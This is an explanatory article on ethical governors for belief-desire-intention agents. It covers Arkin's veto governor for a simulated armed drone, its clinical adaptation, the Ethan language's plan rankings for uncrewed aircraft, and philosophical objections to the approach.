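# Ethical governors in belief-desire-intention agents

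## BDI agents and the idea of an ethical governor

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that chooses what to do using explicit beliefs about the world, desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it is committed to). Engineers have built such agents to sequence aircraft, diagnose faults on the space shuttle and control robots. An ethical governor is a component that evaluates an agent's proposed plans or actions against explicit ethical rules before the agent executes them. It can block a proposal, rank another above it or, in some designs, make its own. The roboticist Ronald Arkin introduced the idea for autonomous weapons, and later researchers applied it to patient care, uncrewed aircraft and BDI agents in general.

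BDI agents suit this kind of supervision because they store their goals, their candidate plans and the conditions for choosing each plan in a form that another program or a person can read.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The BDI model comes from philosophy. In a 1987 book, Michael Bratman argued that intentions play their own role in practical reasoning and do not reduce to beliefs and desires. A woman may want both to finish a report tonight and to see a film, and her desires do not settle which she will do. Once she intends to finish the report, she stops weighing the two and starts planning the evening around the work. Bratman called what the intention adds "commitment".

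Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, turned this into an engineering argument, using air-traffic management as their example. Such a system needs beliefs because each sensor reading covers only part of the situation, so the system has to keep a running picture, which may be wrong. It needs desires because it has many objectives at once and cannot always achieve them all. With only beliefs and desires, it could recalculate the best action at every moment, as decision theory recommends, but the wind might shift while it was still calculating. It could instead run a chosen procedure to the end, like an ordinary program, but it might then complete a procedure that no longer made sense. Intentions are a compromise between these approaches. The system records its current course of action, keeps to it, and reconsiders only on certain occasions. In OASIS, a system then on trial at Sydney airport,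 the agent that ordered the landings kept its schedule, even if the wind changed, until it believed that all the aircraft had landed or that the next one could not make its slot.

Designers choose how firmly an agent holds to its intentions, and Rao and Georgeff describe three levels of commitment. A blindly committed agent rejects any new belief or desire that conflicts with its existing commitments. A single-minded agent lets its beliefs change and drops intentions accordingly, and an open-minded agent also drops them when its desires change.

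The full logic of beliefs, desires and intentions is too slow to run inside a working agent, since a theorem prover may take an unbounded time to reach an answer. Practical systems therefore simplify it by storing beliefs as plain facts, without "or" or "if", and keeping know-how in a library of plans. Each plan has a trigger (the event that calls it up), a guard (conditions the agent must believe) and a body of steps. AgentSpeak, a language that Rao published in 1996, follows this scheme, and Jason is an interpreter for an extended version of it. Gwendolen, another BDI language, belongs to a toolkit for model checking, an automatic search through every state a program can reach.

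Programmers usually write the plans. The BDI model covers how an agent chooses and executes plans, but leaves creating them to the designer or a separate planning program. The plan library therefore limits both the good and the bad that the agent can do, and the agent cannot choose a considerate plan if nobody has supplied one.

### One pass through the reasoning cycle

Consider a home-care robot that reminds a resident to take her medicine. Its programmer has given it three plans, in a simplified AgentSpeak notation:

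```
+due(Medicine) : true
    <- !reminded(Medicine).

+!reminded(Medicine) : resident_in(Room)
    <- go_to(Room);
       say(Medicine).

+!reminded(Medicine) : reachable(daughter)
    <- message(daughter, Medicine).
```

The trigger comes before the colon, the guard between the colon and the arrow, and the body after the arrow. A plus sign indicates something new, and an exclamation mark indicates a goal. The first plan therefore responds to a new belief that some medicine is due, and the other two respond to a new goal of having given the reminder. The steps in the body are actions or further goals. Capitalised words are variables, which the agent fills in from its beliefs.

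The robot receives two percepts: the clock reads nine in the morning, and a motion sensor detects someone in the bathroom. The agent adds `due(heart_tablet)` and `resident_in(bathroom)` to its beliefs. It already believes that the daughter is reachable. The belief about the tablet triggers the first plan, whose single step gives the agent the goal `reminded(heart_tablet)`. That goal matches the triggers of the two remaining plans, and both guards hold, so both plans are applicable.

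The agent must now select one applicable plan. Many systems take the first in the list, including the small Python BDI library that Bremner, Dennis and colleagues wrote for their experiments in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019). The robot's agent commits to the plan of going to the resident, which becomes an intention, and the robot begins the first action by setting off for the bathroom. An interpreter may spread these steps over two or three passes. On each pass it reads new events, carries out a step, and drops any goal that the agent has achieved or can no longer achieve.

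No step in this cycle checks whether a robot should enter an occupied bathroom. The other plan is also flawed, because it discloses the resident's prescription to her daughter, possibly without the resident's consent.

### Where a filter can act

A designer can insert an ethical check at three points in the cycle. The earliest is when the agent adopts a goal. If the resident has told the robot to stop reminding her, a filter can reject the goal of reminding her before the agent considers how to achieve it. But a goal specifies little about the means. Reminding the resident is harmless in itself, and the problems come from the two ways of doing it.

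At plan selection, the filter can compare the candidate plans. *Engineering norm aware BDI agents*, a 2026 workshop paper, reviews earlier systems of both types. These systems check norms, which are rules that make something obligatory, forbidden or permitted and which logicians formalise in deontic logic. One system, NBDI, considers norms when the agent selects its goals and allows the agent to violate them. Another, ν-BDI, lets the agent decide which norms to violate and then select the plans with the highest utility, assuming the agent knows the utilities.

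A filter's last chance to intervene is just before an action runs, when the agent's beliefs are most current. Suppose the resident was in the kitchen when the agent chose its plan, but went into the bathroom while the robot was rolling down the hall. A filter that acted only at plan selection would miss this change. Commitment makes the problem worse, because an agent with OASIS's kind of commitment gives up a plan only when it believes that the plan has succeeded or cannot succeed, even if the plan has become wrong on the way. However, a late filter judges one step at a time, and stopping halfway can be worse than finishing. For example, a robot that is helping someone out of a chair should not halt with her weight on its arm.

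Bremner and colleagues chose a place between these last two. They observe that most robot controllers have three layers. The top layer sets goals, such as fetching a beer from the fridge. The middle layer breaks a goal into tasks, such as moving to the fridge and opening its door, and the lowest turns tasks into motor actions. Their ethical layer receives the proposed tasks and passes the most ethically appropriate one to the action layer, because tasks were the level that best fitted the rules they had adopted. A rule against letting people come to harm is hard to apply to a single arm movement or to a goal such as fetching a beer.

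### Veto and ranking

Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, surveyed the implemented systems and found that most of them veto or rank the options that an underlying system generates. A veto blocks an option, whereas ranking lets the best available option run even if it is bad.

The nine o'clock reminder shows how a governor that vetoes plans differs from one that ranks them. Suppose the governor holds two ethical principles, meaning statements that the agent treats as wrong to make false: no machine enters an occupied bathroom uninvited, and nobody learns of the resident's health without her consent. Each applicable plan violates one of them, since entering the bathroom breaks the first and messaging her daughter breaks the second. A governor that vetoes every violation removes both plans, so the robot does nothing. A governor that ranks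 plans also needs information about which violation is worse. If intruding on the resident is worse than telling her daughter, the robot sends the message.

Vetoes usually enforce hard constraints, which exclude an option whatever the alternatives are. Rankings usually express soft constraints, which count against an option but which the agent may violate when nothing better exists. A designer can combine the two by vetoing a few outcomes and ranking everything else. Arkin's governor vetoed any use of lethal force that violated a prohibition or left an obligation unfulfilled. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) proved a softer guarantee, that their agent never executes a plan it knows to be unethical unless it has no ethical plan to choose. This guarantee depends on the agent's beliefs, so a robot that wrongly believes the bathroom is empty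 can walk in without breaching it. It also allows the agent to choose the least bad plan when every plan is bad.

Whether a veto or a ranking is better depends largely on what happens when the agent does nothing. A weapon that holds its fire is usually in an acceptable state, so a veto is usually safe. An aircraft that has to make an emergency landing cannot safely do nothing. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) discusses an uncrewed aircraft whose agent must select some plan in any situation. There, a governor that vetoed every imperfect landing site would cause the crash it was meant to prevent. The medicine reminder falls in between, because one missed tablet may or may not matter. A pure veto cannot take this into account, because it examines only proposed actions. A ranking can include inaction as an option and count the violations it involves.

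Ranking also has drawbacks. It always permits some option, even when all of them are bad, and the choice is only as good as the ordering someone wrote. Neither method helps when the right action is not among the options. The robot could knock on the bathroom door and call out, but its library has no such plan, and a governor that only evaluates proposals cannot add one. Bremner and colleagues therefore argue that an ethical layer should be able to generate options as well as evaluate them.

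### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

The robot's programmer could keep it out of the bathroom without a governor by adding `not private(Room)` to the guard of the second plan. The philosopher James Moor's classification of agents, set out for general readers in Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, describes how this differs from using a governor. An ethical impact agent only has ethical consequences. Dennis and Fisher's 2024 paper gives the example of a fitness tracker, which may improve its owner's health. An implicit ethical agent responds to given situations with automatic reactions built in by its designers. An explicit ethical agent applies general principles of conduct to the situation at hand. The highest category is the full ethical agent, which on Dennis and Fisher's reading can decide its own criteria of right and wrong. They add that most experts believe no existing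 system does this to any meaningful extent.

The robot with the extra guard is an implicit ethical agent. It stays out of the bathroom, but every future plan that moves it around the house will need the same guard, and a programmer may eventually forget to add it. With a governor, programmers state the principle once and it applies to every plan, including those added later. *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) describes implicit agents as machines designed to avoid unethical outcomes and explicit agents as machines that can reason about ethics. In practice, one agent can be both. Ethan, a BDI system in Dennis and Fisher's 2018 survey, relied on tested or verified behaviour in normal circumstances and used explicit ethical reasoning only in exceptional ones.

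For a robot with three plans, an extra guard is probably better engineering than explicit ethics. The case for explicit ethics grows as the environment becomes less certain, because designers cannot work out in advance the ethics of every course of action the system might face.

Designers put the ethical rules in a separate layer mainly so that people can inspect them. BDI languages draw on logic programming, so a person can trace a decision as a deduction from the agent's beliefs, through the rule they satisfied, to the resulting action. Bremner and colleagues argue that extracting such an explanation is often difficult with a utility function and virtually impossible with an artificial neural network. A separate layer is also easier to verify because engineers can check it without checking the rest of the controller.

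Separation also allows a governor to supervise a system that nobody can inspect. Dennis and Fisher point out that planning and learning techniques are inherently hard to verify. A governor can evaluate a proposal by its effects, without information about how a planner or trained network produced it. Much of the difficulty lies in translating sensor data and predictions into the terms of the rules. In the case studies that Dennis and Fisher surveyed, the component that did this was either very simple or an oracle that supplied the facts ready-made. If the translation is wrong, the governor can approve a harmful plan and still leave a readable record of its reasons.

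The literature is less settled on whether an explicit agent must also be able to justify its choices. In 2018, Dennis and Fisher read Moor's classification as requiring this. In 2019, writing with Bremner and Alan Winfield, they treated justification as characteristic of full moral agents and required only that a robot's reasoning take ethical considerations into account.

Dennis and Fisher make the developer or deployer responsible for ensuring that an explicitly ethical system's reasoning is ethical, because such systems are not full moral agents. The design of a governor supports this view, since people choose the principles, decide which violation is graver and build the part that supplies the facts. They have no agreed code to copy. Bremner and colleagues used Asimov's three laws of robotics, which come from fiction, purely as a test case, and acknowledged the laws' obvious shortcomings.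 The resident and whoever builds and installs her robot must also decide whether an undisturbed bathroom matters more than a confidential prescription before the governor can rank the two plans.

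## The veto governor: Arkin's design

Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan built the first ethical governor at the Georgia Institute of Technology and presented a working prototype in 2009. According to Dennis and Fisher, it is generally credited as the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. The US Army Research Office funded the work, and the prototype supervised a simulated uncrewed aircraft armed with missiles and bombs. In *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment (ARO)*, Arkin's Mobile Robot Lab described the goal as "an artificial conscience" for a robot. The component takes its name from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running within safe limits.

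The aircraft's software had a planning layer above a set of reactive behaviours and was not a BDI agent. Arkin's team added the governor between the controller and the actuators, which move the aircraft and release its weapons. The governor acts just before an action runs and needs only the proposed action, data about the surroundings and a set of rules. It does not inspect beliefs, goals or intentions of the kind that an AgentSpeak program stores. The team noted that it could also supervise a purely reactive robot with no plans. Because the governor depends so little on the system above it, BDI researchers could borrow the idea without the rest of the aircraft's software.

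### One proposed attack

In one demonstration the aircraft patrols a fixed route. Its orders allow it to attack enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two marked kill zones. In one of these zones it finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery, and its controller issues a command to attack them. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, a 2012 restatement of the design, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner say they modelled the scene loosely on a real event.

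The command goes to the governor instead of the weapons. An evidence generator combines it with sensor data, mission orders and any outside intelligence, and turns the result into simple statements: the target is in a kill zone, the aircraft has identified it, it is a group of soldiers, and it is close to a cultural landmark. The part of a governor that does this translation is called its evidential reasoner. The generator puts the statements on a blackboard, a memory the rest of the governor can read, and recomputes them whenever the controller proposes an action.

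Another component, the constraint marshaller, then fetches the rules in force. Long-term memory holds prohibitions from the laws of war, which rarely change, and editing them requires a special two-key permission. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement, a military command's orders on when its forces may fire during a particular mission. These rules can forbid the aircraft to attack or require it to.

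Each rule is a record that Arkin's team called a constraint. The one that matters at the cemetery looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Active | Yes |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | A passage protecting buildings for religion, art, science and similar purposes from attack |
| Logical form | `TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark` |

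"Discriminated" means that the aircraft has classified the target with enough confidence. Each constraint's classification field only sets the order in which the governor considers the constraints. The verdict depends on the logical form, and the descriptions let an operator read why the governor stopped an attack.

The constraint interpreter, a logic program in Lisp, checks each logical form against the statements on the blackboard. An attack can go further only if every active prohibition comes out false and at least one active obligation comes out true. If *F* is the set of active prohibitions and *O* the set of active obligations, the condition is:

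(∀c ∈ F: c is false) and (∃c ∈ O: c is true)

At the cemetery, both conditions of the cultural-property rule are met, so the rule prohibits the attack. The interpreter sends a suppression message to the lethality permitter, the gate between the controller and the weapons. The permitter replaces the attack with the null response (ø), and the aircraft continues its mission. The governor also reports the violated constraint to the operator and to the planning layer, which can look for another course of action. The 2012 definition also allows a governor to substitute an acceptable alternative for the forbidden action, an option that other researchers developed much further.

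The governor stopped this attack because of where the soldiers were standing. The rule has no term for funerals, and it would have evaluated to false if the mourners had gathered in an open field.

Adding a prohibition can only reduce the attacks that the governor allows, and adding an obligation can only increase them. With no obligations loaded, the aircraft can never fire. An obligation in this design is closer to a licence to fire than a duty, because the governor only evaluates attacks that the controller proposes. If the controller never proposes to attack a convoy, an order to engage convoys has no effect.

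Arkin and his co-authors considered ordinary predicate logic sufficient for the governor's rules because the laws of war and rules of engagement are fairly clear about what they forbid and require. They expected deontic logic to suit healthcare better.

### Choosing how to attack

An attack that satisfies the constraints must also be proportionate, which in just war theory means the harm must not outweigh the military gain. The traditional doctrine of double effect excuses civilian deaths that an attacker foresees but does not intend, if they are proportionate. Arkin's team adopted the philosopher Michael Walzer's stricter version, the principle of double intention, which also requires the attacker to try to minimize those deaths.

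The governor starts with the most effective weapon and considers the points from which the aircraft could release it and still destroy the target. It discards every point where releasing the weapon would break a prohibition, then chooses the remaining point with the least expected harm. If that harm is too great, it tries a less powerful weapon, and if it runs out of weapons, it blocks the attack.

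A table sets how much collateral damage the governor accepts at each of five levels of military necessity, a measure of the target's importance. The governor accepts none at level one, low damage at level two, medium damage at levels three and four, and high damage at level five. The team called these values purely hypothetical, but any real version would need such a table, and someone would have to choose its values. Arkin's governor therefore combines a veto with a ranking. The prohibitions hold however important the target is, and the governor weighs only the remaining harm to civilians.

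In the other published scenario, the aircraft finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The mission has a necessity of two. No prohibition rules out the attack itself, and the aircraft is obliged to engage enemy convoys, so the governor searches for an acceptable release point. It rejects one that would damage the hospital, because that would break a prohibition, and one that would damage the apartment building, because that would exceed the limit for collateral harm. It then finds a point that spares both buildings and allows the attack, though the people in the taxi may still die. Arkin's team did not treat this as a failure, since no release point would have avoided all civilian casualties and the table allowed a few. The governor followed its rules correctly, but someone who rejects the table will not regard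 the result as ethical.

For both demonstrations, the team set the controller to attack every enemy it identified, even when the rules forbade it, so that the governor would have something to stop. In the cemetery demonstration, the governor stopped the attack. The team would have expected a deployed controller to have ethical limits of its own.

However, a controller that always makes the same blunt proposal is an easy test, because it never searches for a harmless-looking action that would lead to the same result. The designers also chose the landmarks, weapon data and constraints, and ran everything in their own simulator, MissionLab. The scenarios are good evidence that the algorithm does what they intended, but they provide no estimate of how often it would fail.

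### What if the target is misidentified?

Every step after the evidence generator depends on its statements being true. In the design, the perception system attaches a certainty λ to each classification, such as "combatant", and the governor compares λ with a threshold τ that people set before the mission. If λ is below τ, the aircraft may not attack, although it can manoeuvre for a better look. If λ is above τ, `TargetDiscriminated` is true, and the logical forms do not record how far λ exceeded τ.

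Arkin's team called accurate identification a major assumption of the research. In 2012, Arkin and colleagues conceded that it was beyond the state of the art in most situations. They believed that machines would eventually do it better than people because machines can process data faster, carry more kinds of sensors and draw on networks that no soldier could follow. The demonstrations did not test that belief because the scenarios supplied the facts in advance.

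The governor handles doubt about the target well, because doubt lowers λ and leads to refusal, but it has no defence against a confident mistake. Suppose the aircraft mistakes three buses of wedding guests for a military convoy, with a certainty just above the threshold. The blackboard lists an identified enemy convoy in a kill zone. No prohibition applies, the obligation to engage convoys holds, and if the search finds an acceptable release point, the attack goes ahead with no violation recorded. A missing fact can be as dangerous as a false one, because a prohibition blocks an attack only when its logical form comes out true. The rule about hospitals therefore doesn't protect a clinic that is missing from the map.

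Arkin and his colleagues also added an ethical adaptor, which acts after each attack. It compares the observed harm *d* with the predicted harm *d̂*, and if *d − d̂* exceeds a tolerance, it increases a number called "guilt". They stress that the robot feels nothing. As guilt rises, the adaptor disables the most destructive weapons first and finally all of them, until people have reviewed the mission.

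The amount the adaptor adds is *a(β − θ)*, where β is a weighted total of casualties and damage, θ is a threshold set for the robot, and *a* is a factor between 0 and 1. The factor can be lower when the mission is more important, so the same deaths add less. In the published test, an uncrewed helicopter drops a bomb expecting no civilian casualties, and ground forces then find two dead civilians. The adaptor can make a second mistake less destructive only if someone discovers and reports the first.

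### Matthias's objection

The philosopher Andreas Matthias objected to the ethical governor on grounds that better sensors would not address. In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), he argued that the comparison with Watt's governor is dangerously misleading. The owner of a steam engine wants it to run within its limits, so the governor serves the owner's interests. An army wants to win, and an effective ethical governor would sometimes hinder it. Matthias concluded that this conflict of interests makes effective control impossible.

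In an interview with the German magazine *360°* (Reisener and Lehr, 2012, *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*), he said that an impartial morality would occasionally favour the enemy. No army can accept that, he said, so it will install an interpretation of morality that favours its own side.

The design partly supports him. Operators can switch rules off through each constraint's "active" field, and the army writes the rules of engagement. The two-key permission protects the laws of war from casual editing, but presumably the same army holds both keys. Still, "impossible" seems too strong. Armies already submit to courts martial and treaties, partly because they fear prosecution or the loss of allies, and an army with those fears has a reason to want a governor that works.

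Matthias also objected that the metaphor reduces ethics to a feedback loop, in which a device corrects deviations from a reference action. The 2009 prototype does not quite fit this description, since it measures no deviation and only passes or blocks what it receives. The ethical adaptor comes closer. Matthias thought the loop leaves out conscience and dissent, which are harder to supply. In the interview he recalled Germans who refused orders under the Third Reich, and people in the Arab Spring who refused to shoot at their fellow citizens. Arkin's governor can block an attack, but only under rules its owner has loaded into it, and it cannot object to those rules.

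Arkin and Matthias also disagreed about how law relates to morality. Arkin and colleagues argued that a robot that strictly obeys the laws of war does show compassion, because those laws already protect civilians, the wounded and civilian property. Matthias thought this kind of reasoning confused laws, just war principles, military orders and moral rules with one another. In the interview, he took an example from the Kosovo rules of engagement, which Arkin quotes in his book. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects, but another makes an enemy aircraft a legitimate target if it is flying over enemy territory, which Matthias took to include airliners.

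Arkin's algorithm would resolve this contradiction by checking prohibitions before obligations, so the robot would not attack an airliner it recognised as civilian. But this would work only because an engineer had entered one sentence as a prohibition and the other as an obligation. Matthias's deeper complaint was that a closed circle of military officials writes the rules, a few developers turn them into secret code, and neither the public nor the enemy can check that the machine follows them. He wanted public code, democratic control and moral modules from independent designers.

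Reisener and Lehr suggested to Matthias that human soldiers also behave unethically under stress. Arkin had a similar reason for his research, as he hypothesised that robots could eventually act more humanely than soldiers. Matthias replied that some shoppers steal, yet nobody proposes to leave all shopping to machines. He accepted that someone might conceivably build a machine that behaved better than a person if there were independent designers, open code and a moral consensus about war, but he thought that none of these conditions held. Much of his argument is therefore about military institutions, and it is weaker where the rules are public and the machine's owner has no enemy.

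### The same design in a clinic

Arkin intended the architecture to be general. When a Robohub interviewer asked whether it could govern service robots, he cited a healthcare version. *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Shim and Arkin, 2015) describes this version, which was designed for people with early Parkinson's disease. Patients may lose control of their facial muscles, and the relationship suffers when caregivers misread their blank expressions. A robot would observe patient and caregiver during a session and intervene if it detected a threat to either person's dignity.

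The evidence generator and the blackboard remain, but the governor now monitors people instead of intercepting commands, and it cannot veto what they do. Shim and Arkin therefore replaced the constraints with if-then rules, each with an extra field that calls up a response. The military governor could only grant or withhold permission to fire, whereas this one produces speech and gestures. If no rule applies, the robot does not intervene in the conversation.

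Shim and Arkin drew six rules from clinical manuals. Four are prohibitions on the patient yelling, swearing, interrupting or staying silent for too long. The other two are obligations for the patient to remain until the end of the session and for everyone to stay safe. To detect yelling, the robot measures the patient's average loudness α over a few minutes, then applies the rule when the voice stays above α + τ for longer than a set time. A pressure sensor in the chair detects when the patient leaves, with a delay so that a change of posture does not count. These facts are much easier to establish than whether a distant figure is a combatant.

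When several rules apply, the robot follows an expert's priority order, with safety at the top, and picks at random between rules of equal rank. It speaks only one line at a time but can combine gestures that do not need the same motors. With an angry patient, it might turn its head and suggest that the patient calm down. It does not repeat an intervention that has already failed.

Five of the six rules monitor only the patient, so a caregiver who shouts at the patient triggers no rule unless someone has listed shouting as a safety risk. This focus on the patient is odd in a system meant to protect patients from stigma. It probably comes from the manuals, one of which covers outpatient treatment for substance abuse and advises staff on managing angry patients. An occupational-therapy expert on Parkinson's disease reviewed the rules and asked for changes to interventions that seemed to blame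 patients.

Shim's project page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, describes a partial remedy. An ethical adaptor looks for moments when the patient feels shame and the caregiver shows too little empathy, and it responds with body language. The governor is reserved for more extreme situations. In *A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Pettinati and Arkin (2018) later modelled the relationship itself, so that the robot identifies a problem between the two people and then chooses its intervention.

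Evaluation of the governor began with that single expert's review. Shim's team then implemented the governor on a humanoid robot, recorded it intervening in simulated sessions, and showed the videos to people aged 60 or older in formal interviews. The interviewees judged whether the robot's responses were appropriate, and the team used their comments to improve the rules. Viewers can identify tactless remarks from videos, but only sessions with real patients and caregivers could establish whether the robot protects people's dignity.

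## Ranking plans inside the agent

Ethan, a BDI programming language, puts the ethical check inside the agent and ranks the agent's plans, whereas Arkin's governor is outside the controller it supervises and vetoes forbidden attacks. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues introduced Ethan in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013) as a prototype for uncrewed civilian aircraft. The same team developed the approach further in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016).

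The team wanted to help regulators certify such aircraft. When a regulator licenses a human pilot, it assumes that she will not use the aircraft to commit murder, and that she will break the Rules of the Air, the legal code for flying, if a life depends on it. Nobody can inspect a pilot's mind to confirm this, but software is easier to inspect, so engineers can write down ethical requirements and check them. One requirement the team had in mind was that an aircraft should never choose a dangerous action unless it has no other option. A pure veto would forbid the action even then, so Dennis and colleagues treated ethical principles as soft constraints.

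### When the ethical reasoning starts

Ethan extends Gwendolen, the BDI language designed for model checking. In normal operation an Ethan agent behaves like any other BDI agent and uses the plans its programmer supplied. The team assumed that these ordinary plans were ethical, and relied on earlier formal verification that they followed the Rules of the Air. The agent turns to its ethical policy only when no ordinary plan applies, or when it has tried the plans it has and none has worked. The full procedure runs as follows:

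1. The agent collects the applicable plans from its library.
2. It removes every plan it has already tried for that goal.
3. If no plan is left, it sends an external planner the goal and the ethical principles that matter in the current situation.
4. The planner returns new plans, each labelled with the principles it may violate.
5. The agent commits to the least unethical plan and returns to its usual reasoning cycle.

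The planner receives the principles but not their ranks. The team considered sending the planner the whole policy so that it could return only the best plan, but decided that an aircraft might need to keep its policy private. They did not build a general planner, so each scenario used a hard-coded substitute that returned a few plans with the labels already attached.

In her lecture slides *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis describes this arrangement as ethical reasoning used as a fallback. It keeps the aircraft on well-tested plans for nearly all of its flight, but the guards on those ordinary plans determine whether the agent considers ethics at all. Suppose the Rules of the Air require a right turn, and a glider is flying on the right that the plan's guard does not check for. The ordinary plan applies and carries no ethical labels, so the agent turns right without consulting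 its policy. A good human pilot would break the rule at once, but Ethan considers breaking it only after the lawful turn has failed.

### The plan order

Each entry in an Ethan policy has the form *E(c, φ, i)*, where *c* is a context, *φ* is a principle as it applies in that context, and *i* is a whole number giving its rank. A higher number means a more serious violation. The contexts are phases of flight, such as lining up on the runway or landing, because a movement that is harmless in the air can endanger people on the ground.

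The agent prefers plans that violate the fewest principles, "both in number and in gravity". Let *nₖ(P)* be the number of principles of rank *k* that a plan *P* may violate. To compare plans *P* and *Q*, the agent finds the highest rank *k* at which *nₖ(P)* and *nₖ(Q)* differ. The plan with the smaller number at that rank is more ethical. If the numbers are the same at every rank, the plans are equally ethical.

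The agent compares two plans at the most serious rank where their possible violations differ and ignores all lower ranks, much as people compare two numbers of equal length by the leftmost digit that differs. Lesser violations therefore never add up to a graver one. A plan that may violate one principle of rank 5 is worse than a plan that may violate ten principles of rank 4.

The 2013 definition expresses this order through two conditions, the first of which contains an apparent slip. This condition was evidently meant to make *P* more ethical than *Q* when *Q* violates some principle graver than every principle that *P* violates. As printed, it compares the principles that *Q* violates with one another, and it can never hold because no principle is graver than itself. The slip is harmless because the second condition already covers the cases that the first was meant to catch. It makes *P*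 more ethical when *P* violates fewer principles at some rank and the plans match at every graver rank.

Later accounts of the 2016 system describe the ordering of plans differently. In Dennis's slides, the agent sets aside the principles that both plans violate and compares the gravest of the remaining ones. If those are equally grave, it prefers the plan that violates fewer principles in total. Dennis and Slavkovik, in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, also describe a tie-break that counts violations. All these versions give the same answers in the published scenarios, but they can differ elsewhere. Suppose one plan violates principles of ranks 3, 1 and 1, another violates principles of ranks 3 and 2, and the two principles of rank 3 are different. Comparing rank by rank favours the first plan, because it has no violation at rank 2, while counting violations favours the second.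 Anyone building such a governor has to choose between the two rules, and it is not obvious which is ethically better.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis et al., 2017) traces Ethan's approach to the philosopher W. D. Ross. Ross argued that no absolute moral theory was possible and proposed a set of duties instead, such as avoiding injury, preventing harm and keeping faith with others. Ethan adds a ranking that its designers fix in advance for each context.

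The ranking only works if the agent is in one context at a time. Dennis and colleagues gave an example with two overlapping contexts. One ranks *φ₁* below *φ₂*, and the other ranks *φ₁* below *φ₃*, but neither ranks *φ₂* against *φ₃*. An agent in both contexts cannot tell whether violating *φ₂* or *φ₃* is worse, so it cannot choose between a plan that violates one and a plan that violates the other. The team left this problem for later work.

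### Two emergencies

The team developed its scenarios with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In two of them, the agent has to choose among three bad plans:

| Emergency | Plan | What the plan may cause | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake failure | Turn left | Damage to own aircraft; collision with airport hardware | 1, 2 |
| Brake failure | Turn right | Damage to own aircraft; collision with a person | 1, 3 |
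| Brake failure | Continue straight on | Collision with a manned aircraft | 4 |
| Low fuel | Land in a field with power lines | Damage to critical infrastructure; collision with objects on the ground; breach of the low-flying rule; damage to own aircraft | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Low fuel | Land in a field with people | Collision with people; breach of the low-flying rule | 5, 2 |
| Low fuel | Land on an empty public road | Damage to critical infrastructure; breach of the low-flying rule | 4, 2 |

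In the first emergency, an uncrewed aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead. There are runway lights on both sides, and an airport worker has strayed onto the ground to the right. The guards on the normal take-off plans require the agent to believe that all is well. Once the agent learns of the brake failure, those plans no longer apply, so it calls the planner.

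Continuing straight on is the only plan with a violation of rank 4, so the agent rejects it. Of the two turns, only the right turn has a violation of rank 3, so the agent turns left. The damage to its own aircraft makes no difference, because higher-ranked violations already decide the choice.

A program listing in the 2013 paper prints the four ranks for this scenario in reverse, with damage to the aircraft at 4 and a collision with the manned aircraft at 1. The paper's text gives them in the right order and reports that the agent turned left, and its listing for another scenario also uses higher numbers for graver violations. If an engineer entered the reversed ranks into an agent that treats higher numbers as graver, the agent would rank driving into the manned aircraft as the best plan, and the program would run without an error message.

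The designers also departed from their own general policy, which ranks harm to people as worst, then harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to other property. On the runway, they ranked damage to airport hardware as worse than damage to the aircraft. The agent would turn left under either ranking, but a stakeholder who had approved only the general policy would not have approved this one.

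In the low-fuel emergency, the agent receives a fuel warning and cannot find a safe place to land. It rejects the field with people because landing there involves a violation of rank 5. The two remaining plans each have one violation of rank 4, so the agent compares them at rank 3. It chooses the road because landing near the power lines risks hitting objects on the ground and landing on the road does not.

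### Small risks of grave harm

In Ethan, the planner labels a plan with every principle that the plan risks violating, regardless of how probable or severe the violation would be. Dennis and colleagues stated that they did not consider severity.

Suppose the road is closed in the low-fuel emergency, leaving only the two fields. The occupied field is half a mile wide, with one walker at the far end. Landing in the other field is certain to bring down the power lines. The agent chooses the field with the power lines, however unlikely it is to hit the walker and however many homes would lose electricity. It would make the same choice if the occupied field held a thousand people, because the label doesn't depend on how many people are there.

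A planner could avoid this result by ignoring remote risks, but someone would have to decide how remote a risk must be. This threshold would resemble the certainty τ in Arkin's design, except that it would be inside the planner, where people reading the agent's policy would not see it. Labelling every conceivable risk would be worse. Almost any emergency landing could hit a person, so almost every plan would carry the gravest label, and the agent would choose between them on lesser matters. It could prefer a landing with an even chance of killing someone to one with a one-in-a-million chance, only because the safer landing also broke the low-flying rule.

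Counting principles raises a similar problem. In Ethan, splitting a principle into two of equal rank makes every plan that violates both parts look worse, although the plans have not changed. Dennis and Fisher observed in their 2018 survey that Ethan treats collisions with people and collisions with aircraft as separate principles, although both concern safety. They found no settled understanding of what should count as a single principle.

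An advantage of the simple order is that nobody has to estimate the probability of a collision in the seconds after a brake failure, and a person can check the agent's choice by hand. The order also made Ethan suitable for model checking, which the team used to prove that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan given its beliefs.

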